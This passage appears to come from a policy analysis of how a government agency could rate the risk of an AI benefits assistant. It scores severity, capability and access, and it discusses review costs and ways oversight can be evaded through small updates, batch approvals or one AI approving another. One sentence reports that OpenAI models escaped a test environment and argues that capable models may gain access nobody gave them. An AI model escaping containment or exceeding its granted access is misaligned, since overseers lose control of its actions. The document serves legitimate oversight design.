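Checking a random sample of claims takes far less work than having a person check every one. If reading a file takes 40 minutes, reading all 120,000 valid claims a year would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 full-time employees. Reading a sample of 3,000 would take 2,000 hours, or one employee, and would measure a 2 percent error rate to within about half a point. Reviewing 750 of those files each quarter would usually be enough to notice if the error rate doubled. Sampling can replace full human review for measuring the error rate, but not for protecting claimants, because it can't correct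 errors in files outside the sample.

### A benefits assistant in three stages

Suppose the agency first uses its AI assistant to draft routine letters, such as requests for missing documents, which a clerk checks and sends. A year later the vendor replaces the model with a much stronger one. The year after that, the agency lets the assistant close claims without approval.

The agency could rate each stage by the information in the system, as FIPS 199 does, or by the use, as OMB does. It could also combine several factors. One simple rule would score severity, capability and access from 1 to 3 and add the scores:

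| Score | Severity of a mistake that nobody catches | Capability of the model | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trouble the agency can fix within days | Simple, short tasks | Writes text that a person must send |
| 2 | Income or privacy lost for weeks or months | Tasks that take a skilled person an hour | Proposes actions that a person must approve |
| 3 | Death or permanent harm | Tasks that take a day or more, or breaking into networks | Acts without approval |

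A total of 3 or 4 is low, 5 or 6 is moderate, and 7 or more is high. Any use with a severity of 3 is high regardless of the total, just as a system is high under FIPS 199 if a security failure could be expected to kill someone. The agency does a full review whenever the total rises.

| | Drafts letters | Stronger model | May close claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| By information | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
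| By use | Not high-impact | Not high-impact | High-impact |
| By the combined rule | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, low | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, moderate | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8, high |

The first rating stays the same because the information in the system never changes. The rating by use changes at the most important step, when the assistant gets the power to cut off someone's income. Only the combined rule changes the rating in response to the new model.

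That reaction may be a false alarm, because the assistant still only drafts letters and a better model will probably draft better ones. Stix and colleagues would focus on deployment context, affordances and permissions, because researchers do not yet understand well how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. An agency can also observe access directly, without the testing needed to assess capability.

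The best reason to count capability anyway is that a capable model could get more access than anyone gave it, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped their test environment. Access limits that worked on the old model may therefore fail on the new one. The second-stage review could be short and deal mainly with whether those limits still work.

The combined rule shares a weakness with iPost's points. Adding the scores treats a step up in access as equal to a step up in severity, and there is no evidence for that. An agency should treat the total as a reason to look at a system again, not as a measurement of its risk.

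### Costs, false alarms and small steps

Severity and access change only when the agency decides to use the assistant differently, so re-scoring them costs almost nothing. Capability, however, can change with every new version. Suppose a quick capability test costs $2,000 and a full review costs $40,000. Suppose also that 5 of every 100 new versions are dangerous in their setting, and that the quick test flags 90 percent of the dangerous versions and 10 percent of the harmless ones.

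Out of 100 versions, the test would on average flag 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 harmless ones. Two thirds of the alarms would be false, and staff might start to ignore them. But testing all 100 and fully reviewing the 14 flagged versions would cost $760,000, compared with $4 million for reviewing every version. The test would save $3.24 million but miss one dangerous version for every 200 versions tested. It is worthwhile as long as a missed version costs less than about $6.5 million ($3.24 million / 0.5). That is probably true of an assistant that drafts letters. It may not be true of one that closes thousands of claims a month, so the agency could sensibly skip the quick test there and review every new version in full.

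People can also avoid a review by keeping each change below the trigger. Suppose the agency requires a review when a model's score on some test rises by at least 5 points, and the vendor releases four updates that each add 3. If the agency compares each version with the one before, no update triggers a review, even though the model gains 12 points in total. The second update would trigger one if the agency instead compared each version with the last one it fully reviewed.

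Access is easier to disguise. An agency could keep a clerk in charge of closing claims but have the clerk approve them in batches of 200. The assistant would then get an access score of 2 even though it was effectively acting alone. The agency could also let claims close automatically unless a clerk objects within a day, or have a second AI agent approve what the first one proposes. To prevent this, the rule could assign a score of 3 whenever a claim can close without a person opening its file. An auditor could check this in the system's logs, but could not tell from them whether the person had read the file.
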